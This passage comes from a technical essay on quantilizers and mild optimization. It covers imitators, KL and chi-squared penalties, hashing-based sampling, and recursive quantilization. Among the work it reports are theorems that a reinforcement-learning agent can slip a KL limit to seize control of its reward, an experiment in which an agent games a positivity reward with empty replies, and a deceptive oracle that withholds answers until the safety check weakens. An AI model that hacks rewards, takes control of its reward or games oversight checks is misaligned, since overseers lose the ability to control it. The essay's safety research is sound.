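In practice, the base distribution would come from an imitator, since no one can ask a person for thousands of independent attempts at every decision. A very good imitator might put nearly all its probability on one action, which would leave the quantilizer little to choose from. If one action has a probability of 99.9%, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it at least 90% of the time, however badly it scores. A less accurate imitator would spread its probability more widely, but the spread would reflect the algorithm's quirks more than the person's.

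One reply is that people often fail to take an action only because it didn't occur to them. The designers could therefore predict what the person would do under slightly different conditions, such as with the options reordered, in a warmer room or after thinking of some random words. The researcher who suggested this admitted that each variation can go wrong. A change in temperature, for instance, would spoil a decision about whether to wear a jacket. Still, the method seems workable for many decisions, though the designers would have to trust the person's behavior under all those conditions. The worry is also smaller for long plans. If an imitator is 90% sure of each word in a 300-word plan, the most likely version has a probability below one in ten trillion. But much of that variety may be in the wording rather than in what the plan does.

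A more serious problem is that the imitator may give some probability to actions the person would never take. The usual training method strongly penalizes giving almost no probability to actions the person does take, but hardly penalizes giving a little to actions the person never takes. Suppose an imitator puts 0.1% of its probability on one such action and is otherwise perfect. The KL divergence of the human from the imitator is only 0.001. But if that action has the top score, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it 10% of the time and a 0.001-quantilizer takes it every time. The density ratio relative to the human is infinite in both cases, so an imperfect imitator can fail in the same way as a planner.

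Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a capable agent exploits this weakness in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Their agent learns to earn reward through reinforcement learning (RL), while a KL limit keeps it close to an imitator of trusted humans, as in the usual way of training chatbots. Their theorem uses an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the humans behave. Each hypothesis gets a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in the length of its program, and the imitator updates the weights on the evidence.

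The theorem is about moments when something happens that has never happened before. Call this event E, and let v be any score below the best that the agent could achieve. Then some policy earns more than v, and its KL divergence from the imitator is at most a constant times

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ).

K is the length of the shortest program that computes a given object, ξ is the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant for the code of a search procedure and a few other instructions. The formula does not depend on how safely the humans behaved.

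For each hypothesis about the humans, the proof constructs a second one that makes the same predictions until E occurs and then predicts that the humans will follow a policy that earns more than v. The second hypothesis's program is longer only by the number of bits in the formula, so its starting weight is smaller only by a fixed factor. Because E has never occurred, no evidence so far can separate the two hypotheses. When E occurs, the imitator must therefore give some probability to the high-scoring policy. The agent can wait for E and then adopt that policy with little increase in KL divergence. If the highest scores come from seizing control of the reward, the KL limit won't reliably prevent the agent from doing so.

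More training data helps very little. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues proved that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The same argument applies to quantilizers, because the imitator gives the high-scoring policy at least a fixed fraction of its probability. But how much it matters depends on q. If the twin needs 200 extra bits, the fraction is 1 in 2^200. A single quantilizing step with q = 0.01 uses only 6.6 bits, so a quantilizer that takes one such step is in little danger from this source. But an agent that quantilized every step separately could use up 200 bits in about 30 steps, and a KL budget for an agent's whole lifetime could easily be that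 large.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. A second model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. The imitator was also Mixtral, before any training on this reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or word fragments), and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats, the unit of KL divergence in natural logarithms.

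The agents learned to send empty replies, because the student tended to be silent when the teacher was, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget early to establish this pattern, and continuing it then took almost none. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the change of spacing, and the agent used almost all of it to establish the silence, with only partial success. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

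A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from human behavior than from the imitator. They did not measure how often such conversations occur, but their judgment is reasonable.

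The experiment shows that an agent can find simple, inhuman behavior that an imitator fails to rule out. It doesn't test whether the most rewarding policies are simple in general, which the theorem also requires. The harm was mild, and the selection was stronger than a typical quantilizer's. A 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from its base distribution, less than half the experiment's smaller KL budget.

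### A more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that is pessimistic about what humans might do. It keeps all the hypotheses that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two hypotheses remain. One gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, and the other gives them 50%, 50% and 0%. The pessimistic imitator gives them 50%, 39% and 0%. With the remaining 11% probability, it asks a human for help.

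If the true description of the humans is among the plausible hypotheses, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the humans do. A quantilizer that caps each action at 1/q times the imitator's probability therefore stays within 1/q times the human probability, and the original guarantee holds again. By keeping more hypotheses, the designers can make it as likely as they want that the true description stays in the set, but the agent then asks for help more often. These requests still become rarer over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite even over an unlimited future.

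Nobody knows how to build a practical version. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. They also expect the method to lose some performance, and they aim for a "decently" superhuman agent.

A reader's comment on the forum post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests checking behavior at several scales, so that both the individual words of a conversation and a summary of it have to look normal. This might have caught the silent teacher. But an imitator would presumably have to score the summaries too, and the commenter wasn't sure it would give strange ones a low probability.

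*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the scores instead of the imitator. With an ordinary reward model, a language model did much better when trained under a KL limit than without one. With a pessimistic reward model, it did better without the limit, even though it moved a long way from its starting point. This suggests that cautious scoring can sometimes replace closeness to a base distribution. But the evidence is average win rates, which are weak evidence about rare disasters. Relying on cautious scores also requires the designer to trust the scorer, which isn't necessary with a quantilizer over human actions.

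## Use the strong search only to draw samples

The quantilizer's theorem limits how probable each plan may be, but not how the agent arrives at those probabilities. A designer could therefore use a powerful search to find plans faster than repeated sampling would, as long as the final choice still has the distribution of a quantilizer over γ. The planner's factor M then drops out and the multiplier returns to 1/q.

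Speed matters because plain sampling needs about 1/q draws per good plan. At one draw a second, one machine would take about 32 years to find a plan that people would propose once in a billion attempts. In a 2015 discussion with Taylor, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that any practical algorithm could sample from the distribution the theorem calls for. Taylor replied that drawing many samples and scoring them would work if q isn't too low. Christiano had been thinking of cases where q is too low and the AI has to search.

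Faster sampling doesn't make a small q any safer. If q is one in a billion, guaranteeing at most a 1% chance of disaster requires that no more than one in a hundred billion human proposals end in disaster. So a search is useful when good plans are rare among human proposals and disastrous ones are far rarer.

The theorem also covers only the plan that the agent carries out, not any damage the search might do while running. *Mild optimization*, an article on agents that don't push too hard toward a goal, argues that the power of any optimizer an agent creates should count against the agent's own limit. A correct sampler meets this requirement for plans that build new optimizers, since those plans stay rare if they are rare under γ, but not for the search itself.

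### Reweighting the planner's proposals

The most direct correction is rejection sampling. The agent draws a plan a from the planner's distribution π and discards it if it scores below γ's top fraction q. Otherwise it keeps the plan with probability

γ(a) / (K π(a)),

where K is the largest value of γ(a)/π(a) among the plans in the top fraction. The agent often discards plans that the planner proposes too often, and it keeps neglected ones nearly every time they appear. The plans it keeps have exactly the quantilizer's distribution, and finding one takes K/q draws on average.

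K measures the mismatch in the opposite direction to M. A planner that makes a strange plan a million times too probable has a large M, but this does no harm here because the agent discards the surplus. K is large when the planner proposes some good, ordinary plan too rarely. Suppose q is one in a billion, half the planner's proposals are schemes no human would think of, and the other half come from the top billionth of human plans, in their human proportions. The agent then needs two draws on average. If the planner proposed one of those human plans a thousand times less often, the agent would need about 2,000 draws. If it never proposed that plan, no number of draws would be enough.

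Strong planners tend to fail this test, because they can find a high-scoring plan without finding all the ordinary ones. *A KL-Regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gómez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical planner from robotics. The planner repeatedly samples many courses of action, weights the best ones by their estimated returns, and shifts a bell-shaped distribution toward them. The probabilities are easy to compute, but the final distribution is centered on a single course of action.

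An agent could reweight such proposals anyway, by drawing a fixed number above the threshold and choosing among them in proportion to their weights, w = γ(a)/π(a). Statisticians judge a weighted sample by its effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which is roughly the number of direct draws that the weighted ones are worth. A thousand equal weights are worth 1,000 draws. If 999 of the weights are 1 and the last is 1,000, the sample is worth about four, and the agent picks the heavy plan half the time.

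The effective sample size formula uses only the plans the planner proposed, so it doesn't account for those it missed. If all 1,000 proposals are versions of the same scheme with similar weights, the effective sample size is close to 1,000 even though the planner missed everything else. The missed plans weaken the guarantee: if the planner reaches only a tenth of the top fraction, measured by probability under γ, the multiplier for the plans it does reach is 10/q instead of 1/q.

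Mixing in human proposals solves the coverage problem but eliminates the speedup. If half the proposals come from γ, γ(a)/π(a) can't exceed 2, so the agent can safely use K = 2. But it then needs 2/q draws, twice as many as plain sampling.

A better compromise keeps the cap but doesn't match the quantilizer exactly. The agent draws one plan from π and rejects it if it scores below the threshold. Otherwise, it carries out the plan with probability γ(a)/(qπ(a)), or with certainty if that ratio is above 1. If it doesn't carry out the plan, it does nothing, which we can count as harmless. No plan's probability can then exceed γ(a)/q, however poorly the planner covers human plans. If q is 0.01 and the planner always returns one scheme that people would propose once in a billion attempts, the agent carries out that scheme once in ten million tries. The bound still holds, although the planner's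 narrowness makes the agent useless.

The guarantee has to account for retries, though, because an agent that keeps drawing until something passes will eventually carry out that scheme. If the agent allows itself T draws, the multiplier can be as high as T/q.

All these rules need the probability of a plan under both distributions. Jeremy Gillen, who has worked on making quantilizers practical, suggested correcting an approximate sampler in this way because the right density is easy to compute. That is true when a language model writes a plan directly, since the probabilities of successive words multiply. It isn't true when the model reasons first. The plan's probability is then a sum over every line of reasoning z that could have led to it,

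γ(a) = Σ γ(z) γ(a | z),

and there are far too many to list. Sampling some of them works for common plans, but for a rare plan nearly every sample contributes almost nothing. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have worked on a similar problem. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares two ways of estimating how often a model's output has some rare property. One is importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the property is common and reweights the results. The other extrapolates from the model's internal activations.

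The agent can avoid computing the sum by treating the reasoning and the plan as one object. If every pair (z, a) is at most 1/q times as probable as under γ, summing over z shows that the plan's probability has the same cap. But the reasoning then has to look like something the human or the imitator would have written. The log of a million-step search has almost no probability under γ, so the agent would reject nearly everything the search found, including plans that people commonly propose.

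### Searching for seeds that match a random hash

Hashing avoids computing probabilities. A program that samples from γ turns a string of random bits, called a seed, into a plan. Every seed is equally likely, so a plan that is twice as probable as another has twice as many seeds. To quantilize, the agent needs a random seed from those whose plans score above the threshold.

If the designers just asked a search for a good seed, the search process would determine which one they got. So they first choose a random hash function, which assigns each seed a short string of bits in no useful pattern. They then ask for a good seed whose hash is all zeros. Suppose the seeds are 50 bits long and 2^20 of them, about a million, lead to good plans. With a 20-bit hash, about one good seed will hash to all zeros, so the random choice of hash determines which seed the search can return. In this example q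 is 2^20/2^50, or about one in a billion.

The hash won't always leave exactly one good seed. If it is fully random, it leaves none 37% of the time, one 37% of the time and several 26% of the time. Complexity theorists have dealt with this problem. In 1986, Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed how to sample almost uniformly from the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, given an oracle that answers search questions perfectly. Mihir Bellare, Oded Goldreich and Erez Petrank later made the sampling exactly uniform. Their method uses a shorter hash that leaves perhaps several hundred solutions and has the oracle list them all. If the procedure allows for up to 1,000 solutions, it picks each one on the list with a 1-in-1,000 chance. With 600 solutions, it returns nothing 40% of the time and starts again with a new hash. This makes every solution equally likely,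 whether its list is long or short.

These theorems need a search that never misses a match, but the bound on harm needs much less. If the seeds have n bits and the hash has k, an average of 2^(n−k) seeds survive, good and bad together. The harm from any one survivor is at most the total harm of them all, so even if an adversary picks the worst,

E[c] ≤ 2^(n−k) E_γ[c].

In the example this is 2^30, the same as 1/q. In effect, the hash draws a billion random seeds from γ and the search chooses one, so the multiplier is the same as for best-of-n with a billion draws. The designers don't need to know how many good seeds there are, and they don't need to trust the search as long as it affects the world only through the seed it returns.

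Simon Fischer's *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024) proposes hashing for this situation, in which a powerful optimizer may be working toward some other goal. If S outputs are acceptable, D of those are dangerous, and the hash has m possible values, then the chance that any dangerous output survives is at most D/m, and the chance that no acceptable output survives is at most m/S. With S = 2^60, D = 2^20 and m = 2^40, both are about one in a million. The proof only requires the hash values of any two outputs to be independent and uniform, which simple hash functions can provide. Fischer points out that when about one output survives, the method approximates a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution. Any other base distribution requires weighting the outputs, which hashing seeds does automatically because more probable plans have more seeds.

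A commenter on the post objected that harm can come from what a plan leaves out. An oracle's plan for curing cancer might use a database but never mention changing its default password, and outsiders could then steal the oracle. Most plans would have some gap like this, so picking one at random wouldn't help. Fischer answered that ordinary security can handle human intruders, and that removing a superintelligent adversary would still be extremely useful. The commenter's objection is about the base distribution, since no way of sampling plans will be safe if typical plans are dangerous.

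The same commenter worried that a single bit of choice might be enough to do harm if the oracle could use it to pick the less secure of two databases. Another participant replied that when two outputs survive, the oracle can only choose between two random plans or give no answer, so it can't choose what the bit decides. The bound supports this reply, because doubling the number of surviving outputs at most doubles the expected harm.

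A deceptive oracle might do better by giving no answer. The designers would be tempted to shorten the hash, and Fischer warns that the oracle could keep refusing until the hash was short enough for a dangerous output to pass. Fischer suggests comparing several oracles, but notes that they might all adopt the same strategy. Fixing the shortest allowed hash in advance would also help. If each attempt drops one bit, the multipliers for all the attempts add up to less than twice the multiplier for the last attempt, so the oracle gains little by waiting.

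An honest but incomplete search creates the same temptation. If it can find only one in a thousand of the good seeds, it will nearly always return nothing when given a 20-bit hash. The designers would have to try about 1,000 hashes, which raises the limit a thousandfold, and the plan they eventually got would come from the small fraction of good seeds the search can find.

A learned planner finds good plans quickly because they have patterns in common, but a random hash has no pattern to learn. The planner can do little except produce good seeds and check them one by one, which takes about a million tries for a 20-bit hash. It also has to work backward from plans to seeds. Hashing is therefore better suited to a near-perfect search over a problem with exact rules than to the planners in current AI systems. Even a perfect search would make an imitator's mistakes matter more. If an imitator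 wrongly puts a billionth of its probability on inhuman plans, a search with a billionfold multiplier may return one every time.

### Training the planner to stay close

A designer could instead train the planner itself to behave like a quantilizer, so that every proposal is usable. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* suggests training a distribution P to maximize

E_P[U] − λ D_α(P‖γ), where

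D_α(P‖γ) = log E_P[(P(a)/γ(a))^(α−1)] / (α − 1).

A larger λ keeps P closer to γ. At order α = 1 (taken as a limit), the penalty is the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, the penalty becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio, which makes the optimal P a quantilizer. At α = 0, the penalty barely constrains P, because an agent could take the top-scoring plan nearly every time, imitate γ otherwise, and incur no penalty.

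The high orders are safe but hard to train. The method estimates the penalty from samples of P, and at very high orders the estimate is roughly the largest ratio in the batch. If a plan has a probability of one in a million, 99.9% of batches of 1,000 samples will miss it. A planner could therefore raise a plan's probability from one in a trillion to one in a million, a millionfold increase, and seldom be penalized. Like reweighting, the method also needs computable probabilities.

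In the 2015 exchange, Taylor suggested a way to avoid computing them, similar to a game in Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. The AI chooses actions, and a second system bets at fixed odds that an action came from the AI rather than from the base distribution γ. With suitable odds, the second system can profit only if it finds a class of actions that the AI takes more than 1/q times as often as γ does. Training the AI to make every bet unprofitable enforces the cap for every class that the second system can learn to recognize. Christiano noted that this protects only against learnable cost functions, so it gives up part of the theorem's appeal.

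Gillen proposed in 2023 to get a quantilizer from an ordinary KL penalty by giving every plan above a score threshold the same reward and every plan below it a prohibitively low one. Because the plans above the threshold all get the same reward, the planner does best by keeping them in their proportions under γ. In practice, the threshold would have to be smooth.

The guarantee holds only for a perfectly trained planner. If a plan has a probability of one in a million under γ and q = 0.01, a quantilizer chooses it at most once in 10,000 times. A planner that chooses it 10% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the quantilizer, falls only 0.6 nats short of the best possible objective, so training could easily stop at such a planner.

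### Why the measure of closeness matters

A quantilizer with q = 1/148 has a KL divergence of 5 nats from γ and a largest density ratio of e⁵, or about 148. Its chi-squared divergence, the average density ratio under the new distribution minus 1, is about 147. A designer could therefore set any of these figures as the limit and a quantilizer would just meet it. Other agents that meet the limits can behave very differently. The table gives the highest probability that each limit allows for an event that is rare under γ:

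| Probability under γ | KL limit of 5 nats | Chi-squared limit of 147 | Density-ratio limit of e⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 38% | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 41% | 1.2% | 0.015% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 27% | 0.04% | 0.000015% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 | 20% | 0.001% | 0.000000015% |

Under the density-ratio limit, making γ a thousand times safer makes the worst case a thousand times safer. Under the chi-squared limit, the same change makes the worst case about 32 times safer, the square root of a thousand. Under the KL limit it barely helps, because the KL divergence needed to raise an event's probability grows only logarithmically as the event becomes rarer under γ. A KL limit therefore loses most of the safety of a human base distribution.

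Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit can fail even when it is close to zero. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. If the proxy is heavy-tailed under the base policy, meaning that its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. When the heavy tail comes from the error and V is light-tailed, that policy's true utility may be no better than the base policy's.

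For example, suppose that scores above t occur with probability 1/t². A score above a million then has a probability of one in a trillion. An agent that raises this probability to one in 10,000 increases its average score by at least about 100 points, while its KL divergence from the original distribution is less than 0.002 nats. But the density ratio for those outcomes is 100 million, so even a loose cap on this ratio would prevent the change.

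Relaxing the KL penalty raises true utility without limit if true utility has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility. But Kwa and colleagues think independence usually fails in practice.

They also studied an agent that conditions on a high score, which is what a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the score threshold brings the average true utility down to that of the base distribution. So a quantilizer with a very small q can do no better than plain imitation in this setting, because a density-ratio cap limits the harm from a bad proxy without making the proxy informative.

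To see which case is realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks trained to score text, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model overrated. The highest-scoring text they found got 2.24, while a chatbot's ordinary output averaged 0.33. That text was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, while raising the average score by only about 0.02.

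This is mildly reassuring about those two models. We can infer less from it about disasters, because the 41% in the table doesn't depend on heavy tails. Any bounded score that ranks the disastrous event first gives an agent a reason to choose it.

### Chi-squared penalties in practice

A chi-squared penalty is a compromise between KL and a strict cap. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive one from the assumption that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy. They prove that

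true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r,

where the improvements are over the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward. If r is 0.8, the proxy improves by 3 and χ² is 4, the true reward improves by at least (3 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = 2.25. If χ² is 25, the guarantee falls to zero. The theorem resembles Taylor's worst-case account of the quantilizer. A limit on the average absolute error leads to the largest density ratio, and a correlation, which concerns squared errors, leads to chi-squared.

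The divergence in this theorem compares how often two policies visit each state and take each action there. Chatbot training usually compares only the actions chosen in each state, which can miss gradual drift. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy looked close to it action by action, but over time it left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

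Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty on five tasks. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,250 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
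| Glucose control | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −48,900 | −47,600 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty was always worse than the base policy. On glucose control, nearly all the improvement came from comparing visits instead of actions, and the choice between KL and chi-squared made little difference. On the chatbot, chi-squared's advantage was smaller than the variation between runs with KL. The table shows each method at its best penalty strength, which a designer who couldn't measure the true reward wouldn't know. But chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which may be more useful in practice than its higher peak. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same correlation framework.

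To compare visits, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' behavior apart and used its output to estimate the density ratio. This method resembles Taylor's betting game and has the same weakness. The network learns from samples, so its estimates are least reliable for events that almost never occur in them.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that a chi-squared penalty can also cap the density ratio. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the penalty has strength β, the ideal policy's density ratio is at most about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is roughly 11, while a KL penalty of the same strength allows a ratio of about 22,000. Halving β raises the chi-squared cap only to about 21, because the density ratio grows about linearly with reward once it is above 1, whereas under KL it grows exponentially.

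Huang and colleagues' training method combines the two penalties and changes one line of direct preference optimization, a common way to train language models on pairs of better and worse answers. The standard loss contains log z, where z is the density ratio. They replace log z with z + log z, which penalizes large ratios much more. They prove that, given enough data, the trained model does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well. The data needed grows in proportion to that policy's average density ratio. The standard method can need enough data to cover every policy the network could represent.

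This is the most practical route to something like a quantilizer, since it requires little more than ordinary training. But the cap on the density ratio holds only for the ideal policy. The theorem about the trained model concerns average reward, so an actual network could still give a rare plan a large density ratio.

### Choosing one step at a time

A planner that produces long plans also has to sample them in manageable pieces. Gillen proposes choosing each step with the probability it would have in a complete plan drawn from the quantilizer. If people choose first steps A and B equally often, and 1% of the human plans that begin with A are good enough, compared with 3% of those that begin with B, the planner should choose B 75% of the time. It then chooses the remaining steps the same way. This gives the quantilizer's distribution over whole plans, so it avoids the compounding in Taylor's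 two-game example. The planner can also choose the steps in any other order, such as backward from the goal.

A commenter objected that steps which are each likely can still add up to an unlikely plan, and that exact ways of splitting up the space of plans are probably rare. The objection is strong because the planner has to estimate how often ordinary continuations of each step will succeed. If its errors make each step of a 100-step plan 10% too probable, the whole plan becomes almost 14,000 times too probable. With 1% errors, the factor is only 2.7. Gillen hoped to prove that some approximate methods preserve q, but had not yet worked on it, and suggested rejection sampling as a fallback. Applying the single-draw rule to each finished plan would restore the cap, though the agent would reject more plans as the errors grew.

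Developers of planning systems have generally used these penalties for other purposes. Serra-Gómez and colleagues train a network to supply a planner with proposals, using a KL penalty that pulls the network toward the planner's choices. With no penalty, the network is trained only for high estimated returns, and with an unlimited penalty it copies the planner. Settings in between improved performance on difficult simulated control tasks. But the reference distribution is the output of an optimizer, and it changes as the network and the planner improve each other, so staying close to it does not limit how far either one moves from human behavior.

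## Improve the base distribution in stages

Even perfect sampling from the top of the human distribution can't make a very small q safe. A designer could instead improve the base distribution gradually. The agent would start from human proposals, select mildly among them, and use the selected plans as the base distribution for the next round. After enough rounds, good plans might be common enough that mild selection would find them.

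If the scoring rule stays the same, improving the base distribution in stages only makes sampling faster. The top 10% of the top 10% is the top 1%, so six rounds of keeping the top 10% give the same distribution as a single quantilizer with q set to one in a million. Sampling directly from that quantilizer would take about a million draws per plan. If a model learns to imitate the selected plans after each round, each plan it learns from takes only about ten draws.

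The more interesting hope is that the scoring improves too, because systems from later rounds might recognize harm that people and earlier systems missed.

A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a simple version, in which a generative model keeps training on its own outputs. Designers would keep asking for the work of a pretty good biologist while the model's standard for "pretty good" gradually rose. The reply conceded that this seemed better than asking for superhuman research directly, but called a continuous path from an ordinary human to a very dangerous model "totally plausible."

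### Recursive quantilization

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, sketched a more ambitious version in 2018, formalized it in *Learning Normativity* (2020) and revised it a few weeks later in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. Demski starts from the problem that nobody can write down a scoring rule that is safe to optimize. An AI could learn the rule from people, but then someone has to specify how it should learn. If the AI learned that too, the same problem would come up one level higher. A quantilizer at least limits how hard it optimizes its scoring rule, so Demski proposed using quantilizers at every level, including the levels that choose the scoring rule and the base distribution.

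In the first formal model, each candidate is a bundle containing a scoring function, a base distribution, a value of q and an answer to the user's actual problem. The quantilizer takes the scoring function from one bundle, the base distribution from a second and q from a third, and uses them to select a new bundle. This repeats until another round would not change the distribution of bundles.

Demski noticed that malign bundles in the starting distribution could select harmless-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappear. People could still remove the malign bundles they found at the start, but removing them wouldn't teach the system what else to distrust.

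In the revised version, the candidates are question-answering systems. Users can ask such a system about their own problem, how to score other systems, or which base distribution to select those systems from. People supply the scoring function and base distribution for the first round. The quantilizer selects from that distribution, and the designers train a model to imitate the result with less computation. For the next round, they draw two systems independently from this model, ask one for a scoring function and the other for a base distribution, and quantilize again. No system scores itself, so an independently drawn system has a chance to catch its mistakes.

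The human data would include ordinary questions and answers, and judgments of whether a system's code or individual reasoning steps look bad. The first scoring function takes all this feedback literally. Later ones should get better at inferring what people meant, and might learn, for example, that one person's feedback is less reliable just before lunch.

A reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter* doubted that people can give good feedback at high levels, where they have to judge how a system judges other judges. The reviewer also worried that the first few pieces of feedback might determine how the system interprets everything that follows. Demski replied that a compact system has to use much of the same machinery at every level, so a lesson about one level should carry over to others. To keep early feedback from locking in a bad interpretation, the designers could restart training from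 the first round whenever new feedback arrives. Demski accepts that this would be impractical and offers it as an ideal to approximate.

### How the bound compounds

The revised post also includes Demski's own main objection. If a base distribution leads to catastrophe with probability c, quantilizing it guarantees only that the probability is at most c/q, and repeated quantilizing seems to raise this bound until it guarantees nothing.

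The simplest calculation treats each round's output as the next round's base distribution. After k rounds, the probability of catastrophe is at most

c × q^(−k).

With q = 0.1 and a starting risk of one in a million, the limit is one in 100,000 after the first round and 1% after the fourth. After the sixth it reaches 100%, so it no longer constrains the risk.

Demski suggests that if each round very probably improves the scoring functions and base distributions, later rounds can select against dangers that earlier rounds could only avoid by not optimizing too hard. The risk of each round might then fall quickly enough to keep the total risk negligible, but Demski didn't see how to show that the improvement would be large enough.

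We can at least calculate how large it has to be. Suppose that before each selection, the improved checks leave only a fraction r of the harmful probability in the base distribution. The bound after k rounds becomes

c × (r/q)^k.

It stays bounded as the rounds continue only if r is at most q. With the same q and starting risk as before:

| Harmful probability left by each check (r) | Change in the bound per round | Bound after 6 rounds | Rounds until vacuous |
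|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | × 10 | vacuous | 6 |
| 50% | × 5 | 1.6% | 9 |
| 20% | × 2 | 0.0064% | 20 |
| 11% | × 1.1 | 0.00018% | 145 |
| 10% | none | 0.0001% | never |
| 5% | × 0.5 | 0.0000016% | never |

Checks that catch half of the harmful probability each time allow only three extra rounds. If a system can also do damage while the process is still running, the risks of all the rounds add up, and r must be below q. With r at half of q, the total risk over any number of rounds is at most one in a million.

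Selecting more gently doesn't avoid the problem. With q = 0.5, each check has to remove only half of the harmful probability, but it takes 20 rounds to select as strongly as six rounds do with q = 0.1. In either case, the checks have to halve the harmful probability for every halving of the fraction of plans kept.

This condition is demanding because each check has to detect harm that all the earlier ones missed. Repeating the same check achieves nothing, since whatever passed once will pass again. The designers also have to trust that the checks detect harm, which the original theorem doesn't require.

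### Random errors and drift

Demski also worries about the random choice itself. A quantilizer over ordinary actions can tolerate a mediocre draw, but here a mediocre draw may be used to evaluate the next round. If either the scoring function or the base distribution is bad enough, the result will be bad too, and the procedure will not necessarily correct it.

Suppose one bad input always spoils the result and selection adds no risk of its own. Each new system depends on two earlier ones, so the probability of a bad system nearly doubles every round while it is small. A probability of one in 100,000 grows to about 1% after ten rounds and 73% after seventeen. If a bad input spoils the result only a fraction s of the time, the probability is multiplied by about 2s each round, so it shrinks only if s is below one half. Demski describes a similar requirement as staying in a "basin of attraction,"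 where scoring functions remain good enough to correct random errors and base distributions always contain good candidates.

It may be hard even to start inside the basin. Demski argues that for every system with the right values that fits the human data well, there are probably many with different but equally coherent values. For example, suppose that the right systems make up one in a million of the base distribution and that dangerous ones are a thousand times as common. Then c is about one in a thousand, while q must be about one in a million to isolate the right systems. The bound is about 1,000, which rules out nothing. The dangerous systems may well score badly, since Demski expects them to fit the data poorly, but the designers would then be relying on the scoring function rather than the quantilizer's guarantee.

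The comments on the post contain two main repairs. The first is to start with a working system and sample only systems close to it. This works if harmful changes are rare near an already aligned system, even if capable systems with good values are uncommon among all possible systems.

This improves the bound on risk a great deal. If the probability of harm in the neighborhood of every aligned system is at most c, each round adds at most c/q to the risk instead of multiplying the risk from earlier rounds. With c at one in a million and q = 0.1, the bound after 1,000 rounds is 1%. But the designers now have to trust up to a thousand neighborhoods, and their experience of human behavior gives them little evidence about most of these.

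"Close" is also hard to define. A small change to a network's weights might reverse its values, so it seems better to compare systems by their answers. But two systems could differ in only one answer, which makes one system's scoring function favor successors with reversed values. The comment suggests also comparing the answers of the successors each system would select, then the answers of those successors' own successors, and so on. Each extra generation makes sampling much harder.

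The additive bound also assumes that a system is either aligned or not. If systems can become slightly worse at each step, a thousand small steps could add up to a very bad result without any one of them looking like a catastrophe. Another commenter compared this to evolution, in which organisms can't change much within one generation but face few limits on how much they change over many.

The other repair is to stop unless the next system is better than the current and past ones, preferably on several measures, such as its test answers, the safety of its reasoning, and the quality of its scoring function and base distribution. The comment also suggests requiring the chance of catastrophe to halve each time, though it doesn't work out how the risk accumulates.

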